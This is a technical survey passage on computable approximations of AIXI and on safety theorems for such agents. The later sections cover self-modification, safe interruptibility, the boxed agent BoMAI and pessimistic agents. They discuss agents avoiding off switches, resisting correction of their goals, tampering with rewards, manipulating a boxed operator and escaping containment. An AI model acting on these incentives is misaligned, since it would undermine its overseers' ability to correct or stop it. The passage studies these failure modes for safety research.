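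The search mattered less than the predictions in most of these domains. Veness and colleagues replaced ρUCT with a simpler planner that tries each first action many times, then continues at random, without building a tree. In six of the eight domains the score changed by at most 0.03. It fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors and from 3.97 to −0.97 in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to carry out several steps in the right order. Tiger also needed a lot of search, 25,000 simulations per action, whereas 1,000 were enough for good results in most domains.

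The experiments also provide little evidence about exploration through planning, because the agent learned largely from random actions. Under the learning-phase settings, the probability of a random action in rock-paper-scissors was still 0.90 after 10,000 cycles, when the agent already had enough experience to play optimally. In TicTacToe, it was still 0.61 after 500,000 cycles.

### Rival algorithms

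Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI with two other agents that learn a model from histories. U-Tree, by Andrew McCallum, splits histories into states whenever a statistical test shows that they lead to different rewards. Active-LZ, by Vivek Farias and colleagues, builds on Lempel-Ziv compression and has been proved asymptotically optimal for environments that depend on the last $n$ cycles. MC-AIXI matched or beat both on all eight domains.

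U-Tree did well on most of them, but its tests slowed it down so much that 50,000 cycles could take up to two days. Active-LZ kept improving but learned much more slowly, and it could not run on TicTacToe because it lists every possible percept in each cycle. In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) reported that Active-LZ was still suboptimal in rock-paper-scissors after 100 million cycles, whereas their agent, which used a single context tree, played optimally within a million. The factored version needed only 10,000 cycles for a near-optimal score, although the two papers may have used different standards.

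Veness and colleagues wrote their own implementations of both competing algorithms, Active-LZ and U-Tree. They checked that their Active-LZ reproduced its published results, but U-Tree had no public reference version and they had to make many of its design choices themselves, so the comparison with U-Tree is weaker evidence than the one with Active-LZ.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* reports a different outcome from a later test, which compared MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid with an agent that also uses context trees but predicts its own future reward directly and does no search. Relative to computing time, the agent without search did better in all three domains. MC-AIXI ran for only 10,000 cycles, instead of up to 5 million, and used only 40 simulations per action in the grid. The result therefore reflects how much computation the search needs, not the best performance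 MC-AIXI can reach, which the paper accepts is optimal with orders of magnitude more computation.

### Pac-Man

The ninth domain is a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states and an unknown optimal policy. The agent does not know the layout of the maze. It senses only the walls next to it, ghosts and food in a direct line of sight, whether food is near, and whether a power pill is active. It loses 1 point for each move and 50 if a ghost catches it, and it gains 10 for each piece of food and 100 for clearing the maze.

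The agent used a depth of 96 and a horizon of 4, and its score rose with both experience and the number of simulations. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them harmless, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. The short horizon is a likely reason for the erratic moves, since nothing within four cycles distinguishes one direction from the other.

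*Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* (2013) reports that a controller with no memory did nearly as well as the AIXI approximation on a partially observable Pac-Man. The controller could do this because food was plentiful and visible. The AIXI approximation's Pac-Man result therefore shows that the method can cope with a large number of possible observations, but it is weak evidence that the agent learned to keep track of what it could not see.

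### The limitations the authors list

Veness and colleagues name two main limitations. First, the agent will do badly if no tree of bounded depth predicts the environment well, and it will need a prohibitive amount of experience if only a large tree does. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. Second, full Bayesian planning is intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically small, so the agent needs random exploration.

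Most of the later programs listed in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) address the first limitation by enlarging the class of models. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng still called it an open problem whether a good practical approximation of AIXI is possible.

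## Other computable versions and what is proved about each

MC-AIXI is computable because it drops almost all of AIXI's hypotheses. AIXItl, which Hutter proposed a decade earlier, keeps all of them but restricts the policies to programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle.

### AIXItl

Hutter wanted a computable agent at least as good as every program that is at most $l$ bits long and runs for at most $t$ steps per cycle. He doubted that such an agent could itself run in $t$ steps, so he allowed it about $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle, enough to run all of these programs and pick the best output.

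The difficulty is to recognise the best output, since no program can compute its value in the mixture $\xi$. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes the approximation of $\xi$ that is possible in this time as crude. In AIXItl, each candidate program therefore supplies its own estimate. In every cycle it outputs an action and a claim, a number meant as a lower bound on the value it would get if it stayed in control. AIXItl uses the claims as follows:

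1. Before the first cycle, it generates all strings up to a fixed length $l_P$ and checks whether each one is a proof in a chosen formal system.
2. If a string proves that some program never overrates itself, meaning that its claim never exceeds its true value in $\xi$, AIXItl puts that program on a list.
3. It deletes programs longer than $l$ bits and stops the others after $t$ steps in each cycle. A program that runs out of time counts as claiming 0.
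4. In each cycle, it runs every program on the list and takes the action of the one with the highest claim.

Without the proofs, a program that always claimed the maximum value would win every cycle.

In the example with programs P, Q and R and a horizon of one cycle, going left is worth 0.80 if R never prints and 0.31 if it does. Going right is worth 0.20 if R never prints and 0.69 if it does. Without a proof about R, the highest safe claims are 0.31 for left and 0.20 for right, so AIXItl goes left. A proof that R prints would allow a claim of 0.69 for right. If R simulates the six-state machine that runs longer than any physical computer could, no simulation will ever reach the correct answer, but mathematicians have proved that this machine halts. AIXItl would therefore go right if $l_P$ were large enough to include such a proof.

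Hutter proves that, at every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a proof of length at most $l_P$. This follows from the last step, which selects the program with the highest claim. Any program can get onto the list by always claiming 0, but then it is selected only if no other program claims more. A program that acts very well but has no provable lower bound on its value therefore has no influence on AIXItl.

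The theorem also compares programs by the values they claim, which can be lower than the values they achieve. Suppose program C carries out a long project worth 0.9. It claims 0.9 in the first cycle and 0 from then on, so it never claims more than it can achieve. Program D collects small rewards worth 0.1 and always claims 0.1. AIXItl follows C for one cycle, then switches to D and abandons the project. It ends up with about 0.1, although C alone would have got 0.9.

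This cannot happen if each program's claim is at most its expected reward in the next cycle plus its expected claim afterwards, suitably discounted. By induction, the highest claim is then a lower bound on AIXItl's own value. The proofs on AIXItl's list do not require this condition.

Leike shows that AIXItl can also fail because of the formal system it uses for proofs. He constructs a universal machine that runs a search alongside every program, for instance a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If the search succeeded, the program would output a value of 2 for itself, above the maximum of 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves like an ordinary one. But Peano arithmetic then cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it cannot prove that any program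 on this machine never overestimates its own value. AIXItl's list of programs with such a proof is therefore empty.

The computation needed per cycle is infeasible even for short programs. For $l=100$, about 13 characters of text, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need 40,000 years to run each program for a single step. AIXItl must also search through all proofs, though only once. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* compares AIXItl with human thinking, which also estimates the consequences of several reactions and picks the best. He writes that AIXItl is inferior only in that it has to prove its estimates rigorously and finds the proofs by blind search, which takes more time but doesn't reduce quality. He also writes that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, within the same time up to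 a very large constant factor. This holds only if the program's claims are high and have short enough proofs.

Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" as an approximation. A simpler method is to run the algorithm that converges to AIXI's values and stop it after a fixed time. As that time increases, this program approaches an epsilon-optimal AIXI, whereas AIXItl does not converge to AIXI.

### Speed priors

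Another way to deal with silent programs is to give slow programs less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this kind in 2002 and called it the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

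Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Schmidhuber's prior is the same up to a constant factor, except that it has $2^{-2\ell(p)}$ in the numerator, so one extra bit reduces the weight as much as quadrupling the running time.

In the example, suppose that P and Q each take 10 steps. Their weights are then 1/80 and 1/320, so left leads by 3/320. If R has run for 27 steps without printing, it can add at most 1/108 to the total for right, which is less than the lead, so the decision for left is final. More generally, the total prior weight of all strings that no program prints within $t$ steps is at most $1/t$.

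This makes the prior computable but changes the ideal agent. If R prints after 47 million steps and rewards going right, AIXI goes right and an agent with the speed prior goes left. The change is harmless if fast programs generate the agent's world, and the loss bounds depend on a similar assumption.

Filan and colleagues assume that a program can estimate the true probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. Let $L_n$ be the expected loss over $n$ predictions of a predictor that knows these probabilities. The predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ then loses at most

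$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L_nD_n}$$

more, where $D_n$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. If $L_n$ is 1,000 and $D_n$ is 10, the extra loss is at most 220. On a deterministic sequence the informed predictor makes no errors, so the predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ makes at most about $\log n$ of them. Solomonoff's predictor has a constant bound in that case, so the price of computability is a logarithmic factor.

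Filan and colleagues prove the logarithmic bound for Schmidhuber's own prior only on deterministic sequences. Their proof fails for random sequences because it shows only that the prior is at least roughly the square of the true probability. For $n$ fair coin flips, that square is $2^{-2n}$, while the true probability is $2^{-n}$, so the proof would allow a loss that grows in proportion to $n$. Whether the prior predicts random sequences well is an open question, and they suspect that it does not.

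The weaker prior is easier to compute:

| Computing time | Schmidhuber's prior | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| For any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Along a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
| Polynomial for all strings? | no | no |

The algorithm behind these bounds runs all programs in phases, doubling the computation in each phase, and stops once the remaining programs can no longer matter. For Schmidhuber's prior and a string of $n$ bits, about $2n$ phases are enough, which for 20 bits is roughly $10^{14}$ steps. For $S_{Kt}$ the algorithm may need about $2^n$ phases, which for 20 bits would be a number of steps with more than 300,000 digits.

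No algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time. If one could, then, as in the proof that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, a program could use it to always print the bit the prior considers less likely. This program would also run in polynomial time, so the loss bound would allow only logarithmically many errors on its output, but the prior would mispredict every bit.

Vladimir Vovk constructed a polynomial-time predictor in 1989, but the user has to fix the polynomial in advance, and the predictor may fail on any sequence that needs a higher one. $S_{Kt}$ doesn't require the user to choose a polynomial. All of these theorems are about predicting sequences, not about acting, and Filan and colleagues leave practical uses to later work.

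### Trees over logical features

MC-AIXI's trees can use only the last few bits of the history. Φ-AIXI-CTW, the agent of Yang-Zhao and colleagues, uses predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether the observed infection rate is rising. The answers to the chosen questions form a short bit string, which the agent treats as the state of the environment. Context tree weighting predicts the next state and reward from the last state and action, and MC-AIXI's sampling search plans the actions. Because there are few states, the agent can keep its search results from one cycle to the next and needs fewer simulations.

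A user can supply thousands of questions, so the agent first tries to select those that help predict each reward, including rare rewards. It builds decision diagrams from many random subsets of the questions, removes the questions that don't affect a diagram's result, and keeps those that remain most often.

The theorem is Veness and colleagues' first theorem applied to the reward predictions alone. The bound on their total squared error has the same form, except that $D_n$, the distance between the true environment and a hypothesis, covers only the rewards, given the actions and observations. The bound gives convergence if the chosen questions are sufficient to model the true environment. If the selection drops a necessary question, $D_n$ can grow without limit, and no theorem guarantees that the selection keeps the necessary ones.

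In 2022 Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people, linked by the 5,451 connections of a real email network. At each step the agent saw unreliable test results and could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the people or quarantine some of them. It lost reward for each positive test and each intervention, and received a bonus for ending the epidemic. It started with 1,489 questions. The agent improved with experience, while two older methods that learn states by splitting decision trees did not. When vaccines were weak it quarantined almost all the time and ended the epidemic quickly, and when they were strong it mostly vaccinated.

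It also kept vaccinating people who had already reached maximum immunity, because none of the available questions could identify them. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues used a standard feature selection method instead of their own, the agent learned nothing useful. So the result depends on the questions at least as much as on the Bayesian averaging. A follow-up, *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, addresses this by letting a human operator add new models while the agent runs. The agent then adjusts the models' weights.

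### Predicting returns instead of percepts

AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, predicts the return of each available action without modeling the environment or planning. The return is the discounted reward the agent will collect over the next $H$ cycles, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability $\tau$ it acts at random instead.

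AIQI predicts with a Bayesian mixture, as AIXI does, but its hypotheses are rules for predicting returns. The agent learns the return of an action only $H$ cycles later, so AIQI keeps $N$ separate predictors, with $N$ at least $H$. Each predictor uses the returns of every $N$th cycle, which are all known by the time it has to predict again.

As the evidence grows, the predictions converge to the true returns of the agent's own policy. Choosing the action with the highest return improves the policy, which changes the returns, and the process repeats. The theorem is that, for any $\varepsilon$ and suitable settings, the agent's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable value in every environment of the class. AIXI and other deterministic agents cannot achieve this for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, so the permanent random actions matter.

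Even for a modest $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, with each cycle counting 0.9 times as much as the last, the theorem requires $\tau\le 0.001$, at least 1,000 levels, a horizon of 66 cycles and 104 predictors. It also assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture contains the correct rule for the agent's own returns. That rule depends on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the mixture. The known way to meet this assumption for a broad class uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle itself. No program can compute such an oracle.

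Like any agent that learns only the value of its own behaviour, AIQI can choose badly when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose that pressing a button ten times in a row earns 1, starting but not finishing earns 0, and leaving the button alone earns 0.2. If AIQI learns from a demonstrator who finishes only one attempt in ten, it learns that starting is worth 0.1 on average, so it leaves the button alone. An agent with a correct model would work out that it can press ten times and earn 1. In general, if any policy can become optimal while learning from a demonstrator's history, AIXI can too, but AIQI may not.

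The random actions also rule out any guarantee that AIQI never takes a given action. With $\tau=0.001$ and four actions, it takes each action at least 250 times on average in a million cycles, including any it predicts would be disastrous.

The February 2026 tests, in which AIQI did better than MC-AIXI for the same computing time, used context trees as the predictors and set $N=H$. The theorem allows $N=H$ only when $\varepsilon$ is at least 5. Since a shortfall can never exceed 1, the theorem gives no guarantee for the program that produced those results.

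### Networks trained on random programs

The programs described so far store their hypotheses explicitly, but a neural network can learn to imitate the predictions of a Bayesian mixture. We repeatedly draw a hypothesis from the prior, generate a sequence from it and train the network to predict each next symbol. The best possible network for this task predicts exactly as the mixture does. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to Solomonoff's prior by training networks on the output of random computer programs.

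Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote a small programming language with seven instructions, ran random programs for at most 1,000 steps each and kept up to 256 symbols of output from each. As these limits and the number of samples go to infinity, the distribution of the data converges to Solomonoff's normalised prior. A network that fits the data perfectly would therefore converge to that prior too. They call the necessary assumptions "unrealistic", since the network must be able to represent the distribution and training must find the right weights. With the limits they used, the network is also trained towards a different distribution. For example, program R, which needs 47 million steps, would never contribute a symbol to the training data.

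In their 2024 experiments, larger networks predicted better on all the kinds of data tested. On sequences generated by random context trees, the largest transformer matched context tree weighting, the best possible predictor for such sequences. The transformer failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, where LSTMs, an older type of network, did better. Transformers trained on random programs also gained some accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, that they had not seen in training.

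Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, instead generated the data by passing random characters through randomly initialised neural networks. He proved that repeating this step with suitable recurrent networks approaches a universal distribution. He trained a transformer on the results and tested it on six simple datasets that it had never seen. It predicted all of them better than chance, and larger models predicted better. On some datasets it beat a model that predicts the next character by counting which characters have followed the last few, but not on others. Further training on real data was faster and generalised better than training from scratch.

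These results show that the method works on average over sequences like those in the training data. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, October 2026) shows that such an average can imply little about a particular environment. Li and Teng measure the gap $\eta$ between the network and the ideal mixture as the average number of extra bits the network needs to encode a sequence. For an environment whose shortest program has $K$ bits, the total squared error is at most of the order of $K+\eta\,2^{K}$, and it can be that large for infinitely many environments.

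Suppose an environment always prints the same sequence, and its shortest program has 40 bits. The mixture produces the beginning of that sequence with probability roughly $2^{-40}$, so that beginning almost never appears in the network's training data. If the network assigns probability 1/2 to each possible symbol from then on, it loses at most one bit per symbol, and this loss counts toward the gap with weight roughly $2^{-40}$. A gap of a millionth of a bit therefore allows about 1.1 million such predictions. In the environment itself the beginning is certain to occur, and the squared errors add up to about 550,000. The ideal mixture's total is at most $40\ln 2$, or about 28.

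Nobody can measure the gap directly, because it is the network's loss minus the loss of an uncomputable mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the mixture's loss, and their networks had a lower loss than that bound. This shows that the networks learned a lot from the data, but the mixture's loss may be lower still, so the size of the gap remains unknown.

If an agent plans with the network, its actions can also lead to histories that were rare in training. Suwandi (2026) proves in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that the penalties for the two kinds of rarity can multiply. If the agent always takes an action that occurred in only 1 per cent of the training episodes, the 550,000 in the example can become 55 million. The penalty is smaller if the agent learns little about which environment it is in before the predictions that matter. If all environments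 look alike until then, only the factor of 100 for the rare action remains.

Suwandi also shows that computable predictors can have errors of this size, and that no single computable predictor keeps its gap to the mixture bounded as the sequences get longer. For a fixed length, however, the agent's estimate of a policy's value in the mixture is guaranteed to be nearly right if the gap is small and the policy rarely reaches histories that the training data hardly covered.

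### The kinds of guarantee compared

None of the theorems about these programs is a behaviour guarantee.

| Program | What is proved | Kind of guarantee | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI | Its value estimates for a fixed policy converge to the true ones | Limit | Context trees of bounded depth generate the environment |
| AIXItl | Its claim is never below that of a listed program | Value, but only for claims | The rival program has a short proof that it never overrates itself |
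| Predictors with a speed prior | The average extra loss goes to zero | Limit, for predictions only | A program can estimate the probabilities in polynomial time |
| Φ-AIXI-CTW | The total error of its reward predictions is bounded | Limit, for predictions only | The selected questions suffice to model the environment |
| AIQI | Its shortfall eventually stays below $\varepsilon$ | Limit | Grain of truth, and $N$ larger than $H$ |
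| Networks trained on random programs | A small gap to the mixture gives nearly correct values in the mixture | Value, if the gap is known; otherwise none | Training data that covers the agent's own histories |

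## Reading the premises of a safety theorem

A theorem about an ideal agent applies to a program only if the program meets the theorem's premises. Four premises are common in the safety literature on agents like AIXI: the agent maximises exactly, the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, time runs to infinity, and the agent stands outside its environment, so nothing that happens there can alter its computation. Four well-known papers prove theorems that use different combinations of these premises.

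### An agent that can rewrite itself

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent agents would protect their goals, because a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that the result depends on how the agent calculates value.

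In the model, each action has two parts. One part affects the environment, and the other selects the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that always selects its current policy never changes. A utility function gives every history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, discounting later ones by a constant factor per step.

Their example is a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each cycle counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and good play earns 0.5 per cycle. After the replacement, the agent no longer cares about chess, and from the next cycle on it earns 0.1 per cycle by the original utility function.

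| Agent | How it calculates the future | Value of no change | Value of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Scores it with the new utility function | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Uses the current function and assumes its current policy will continue | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Uses the current function and predicts what the new policy will do | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the replacement. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal, and the theorem is about this agent. Let $Q_1(h,a)$ be the value of action $a$ after history $h$, as the original utility function scores it, including the effect of $a$ on later policies. If the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal for this value, and $\pi_t$ is the policy in charge at cycle $t$ after any amount of rewriting, then for all percepts

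$$Q_1(h_t,\pi_t(h_t))=Q_1(h_t,\pi_1(h_t)).$$

The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy in charge acts optimally and considers naming a successor that would act worse after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so naming this successor has a strictly lower value than naming $\pi_1$. An optimal policy therefore doesn't name it, so the next policy is optimal too.

This step needs exact maximisation, since an agent that accepts tiny losses could choose a slightly worse successor in every cycle. Ties are harmless, so the agent may switch to any policy that is equally good on the histories it will actually reach, even one that would act badly on others. The theorem also doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be true, because $Q_1$ uses whatever beliefs the agent has.

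A less obvious premise is that neither the percepts nor the utility depends on which policy the agent names. AIXI violates this premise if its hypotheses can read the whole action, because its mixture then includes programs that give reward 1 for every modification. The theorem would cover AIXI only if its hypotheses received just the part of the action that affects the environment. Another easily missed premise is that the agent knows in advance what each modification will do, which Everitt and colleagues want to relax.

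The constant discount also matters because MC-AIXI plans a fixed number of cycles ahead, so its horizon moves forward with it. Suppose an agent with a horizon of two cycles will choose in cycle 2 between a reward of 0.1 immediately and a reward of 1 in cycle 3. When cycle 2 comes, the agent will wait for the 1. But in cycle 1 it counts only the rewards of cycles 1 and 2, so it would prefer a successor that takes the 0.1. Even if it plans perfectly, the agent gains from rewriting itself by its own calculation.

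The theorem guarantees value as measured by the original utility function. If the designers chose the wrong function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring, since exploration lowers expected utility. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with percepts, so the chess agent may still alter the chess program to report wins.

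### An agent that people can interrupt

An agent that learns from rewards may learn to avoid its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to bring in boxes.

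Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When the operator presses the button in cycle $t$, the agent follows a separate interruption policy with probability $\theta_t$ and otherwise follows its usual policy. A safely interruptible agent learns the task as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Formally, for every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy, there must be a sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 such that, if the interruptions stopped at cycle $t$, the agent's value from then on would approach the best attainable value as $t$ goes to infinity.

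Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that store an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, they move the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\quad\text{(Q-learning)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})\quad\text{(Sarsa)},$$

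where $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning uses the best next action, even if an interruption prevents it.

Orseau and Armstrong show the difference with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action $a$ earns 1 and leads to the second state, and action $b$ earns 0.9 and changes nothing. In the second state, $a$ earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is worth 2 and always taking $b$ is worth 1.8. If the operator nearly always interrupts in the second state, Sarsa learns that taking $a$ in the first state is worth at most about 1.5, so it settles on $b$ and never enters the state where the operator could interrupt it. Q-learning still learns that $a$ is worth 2.

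Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update is changed to use an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action the interruption forced on it. The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite Markov decision process in which every state remains reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often.

Orseau and Armstrong also want a result for much larger classes of environments. Because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, they use an uncomputable agent, due to Lattimore and Hutter, that has a list of all deterministic computable environments. The agent acts optimally for the first environment on the list that fits the history, and occasionally explores at random for about $\log t$ cycles. With $\theta_t=1-1/\log(t+1)$, they prove that this agent's average shortfall, measured as above, goes to zero in every environment on the list.

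Percepts can never rule out the true environment, so the agent eventually settles on some model that fits. If that model's policy kept falling short of the best policy, a few cycles of the right actions would show that the model is wrong. Random exploration without interruptions must eventually include those actions, because the probabilities of including them in each cycle add up to infinity.

This may take a very long time. Suppose the agent has two actions, the operator holds the button down throughout, and only one sequence of ten actions, which the interruption policy never produces, exposes the wrong model. I estimate that the agent needs more than $10^{40}$ cycles before it can expect to have tried that sequence once.

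The theorem also requires the button to fail sometimes. After a million cycles, $\theta_t$ is about 0.93 with natural logarithms, so the agent ignores about 7 per cent of the presses. Without these failures, a constantly interrupted agent would never explore. For Q-learning the failures can be much rarer, because the designers can multiply the gap between $\theta_t$ and 1 by any small constant.

The guarantee of safe interruptibility removes an incentive to avoid interruptions, but it doesn't protect the interrupt button. If the best uninterrupted policy includes selling the button's cable for scrap, a safely interruptible agent will learn to sell it.

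### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to have no reason to seek power in the outside world. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining cycles earn 0. By the time BoMAI's words can affect anything outside, it has already received all the reward it tries to maximise.

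BoMAI plans with its single most probable world model. A human mentor chooses the actions instead in some episodes, with a probability proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability goes to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Both results assume that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

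The room doesn't determine how BoMAI models its reward. One model might predict that the reward is the number the operator types. Another might predict that it is the number stored in the computer's memory, including any later changes. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the history equally well. Under the second model, BoMAI would expect more reward if it persuaded the operator to arrange tampering after leaving.

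BoMAI's prior is meant to favour the harmless kind of model. Each hypothesis is a program that can use only $\ell$ memory cells during an episode but unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight contains a factor $\beta^{\ell}$ with $\beta < 1$, which penalises larger $\ell$. A model that works out during the episode how BoMAI's words will affect the outside world should need more cells than one that postpones this work until the episode ends.

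Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the actions of the same episode caused. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that every non-benign model that predicts accurately enough under BoMAI's own behaviour needs more cells than the true model. The theorem is then

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\Pr\bigl[\text{from some episode on, the most probable model is benign}\bigr]=1.$$

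For the proof, suppose that the models with more cells than the true one together have a thousandth of its prior weight. For one of them to overtake it, their combined predictions must at some point have given the observations at least 1,000 times the probability that the true model gave them. This ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, so the probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1/1,000. The most probable model therefore very likely never has more cells than the true one. Its predictions also become accurate in time, and by assumption an accurate model with so few cells is benign.

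Cohen and colleagues state the bound on large models only for the limit, but the inequality holds from the first episode. The limit is needed only for accuracy. Until the agent's model is accurate, it could be small and non-benign, and no theorem bounds how long this phase lasts. A smaller $\beta$ can prolong it. If $\beta$ is 0.01 and the true model needs a million more cells than a crude rival, the true model starts 6.6 million bits of evidence behind.

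Cohen and colleagues support the assumption by reporting that memory use rises with the size of the environment among the better programs on a reinforcement learning leaderboard. This is weak evidence, because the assumption concerns every accurate non-benign model, not just typical ones.

### Objections to BoMAI

In the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Michael Cohen discussed an earlier version and offered prizes for the best criticism. Several objections concerned the operator. Wei Dai pointed out that BoMAI has an incentive to manipulate the operator into giving the maximum reward. It would also give plausible answers instead of true ones. If asked whether certain symptoms need emergency treatment, it would answer no, because a yes would make the operator leave the room and end the rewards.

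Cohen accepted this but argued that such failures are not existential, so the designers can change the setup and try again, for example by adding a second person who can end the episode. Dai replied that repeated attempts make catastrophic manipulation more likely, such as a persuasive and harmful idea that the operator later spreads. Cohen thought this unlikely, because BoMAI would not be optimising for effects outside the room.

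I think Dai's objection still holds despite the theorem. Under a benign model, BoMAI has no incentive either to cause outside effects or to avoid them, so whatever pleases the operator could still have harmful side effects.

Another objection was that one of BoMAI's hypotheses could simulate a world whose intelligent inhabitants predict BoMAI's percepts correctly for a long time, to gain weight for the hypothesis, and then mislead it. Cohen answered that it would be faster to run the inhabitants' prediction method directly, so the prior, which then penalised computing time, would favour the simpler program. Critics countered that the inhabitants might be easier to describe than their method. One added that such a hypothesis loses weight with each misleading prediction, so it can mislead BoMAI only finitely often, but the theorem allows any finite number of misleading predictions, and one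 could be enough for a disaster.

Paul Christiano showed that a slow model could escape the time penalty by storing its predictions in advance, and Cohen conceded the point. The published version penalises memory instead of time, which answers this objection. Its arguments about the early episodes are still only informal. The main one is that BoMAI would quickly learn that an open door means no more reward.

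Others doubted that the room was secure, since a superintelligent agent might know physics that its builders do not. Cohen described a glass cell inside two vacuum layers and concrete walls, with sensors that would destroy everything if air leaked in. He acknowledged that any proof of the room's security would depend on a list of the ways information can travel.

### An agent that assumes the worst

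*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with no room and no off switch. The agent ranks its hypotheses by current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$ of the total. This $\beta$ is unrelated to BoMAI's. The agent then follows the policy whose worst case across those hypotheses is best.

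Suppose three hypotheses have weights 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. A bold plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under them, and a cautious plan is worth 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. With $\beta=0.95$ the agent considers only the first two hypotheses and chooses the bold plan, whose worst case is 0.8. With $\beta=0.995$ it considers all three, so the bold plan's worst case falls to 0 and the agent chooses the cautious plan, whose worst case is 0.3.

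Such an agent would explore too little, so it can ask a mentor to choose the next action. It asks when even its best plan has a worst-case value of exactly 0, and also at random when imitating the mentor looks sufficiently better than following its own plan.

The safety theorem is about any event $E$ that a program can recognise, within certain limits on time and memory, from the history and the latest action. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is. With probability at least

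$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time during its whole life, though the mentor might. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ compares it with the weight of a variant $\mu_E$, which behaves like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then pays reward 0 forever.

Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ predict the same percepts, so the weight of $\mu_E$ stays at $c_E$ times that of $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent takes $\mu_E$ into account, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst case of 0. The agent therefore prefers a plan with a positive worst case if there is one, and otherwise asks the mentor. The remaining risk is that misleading percepts lower the weight of $\mu$ for a while. The gambler's inequality from the BoMAI proof bounds the probability of this.

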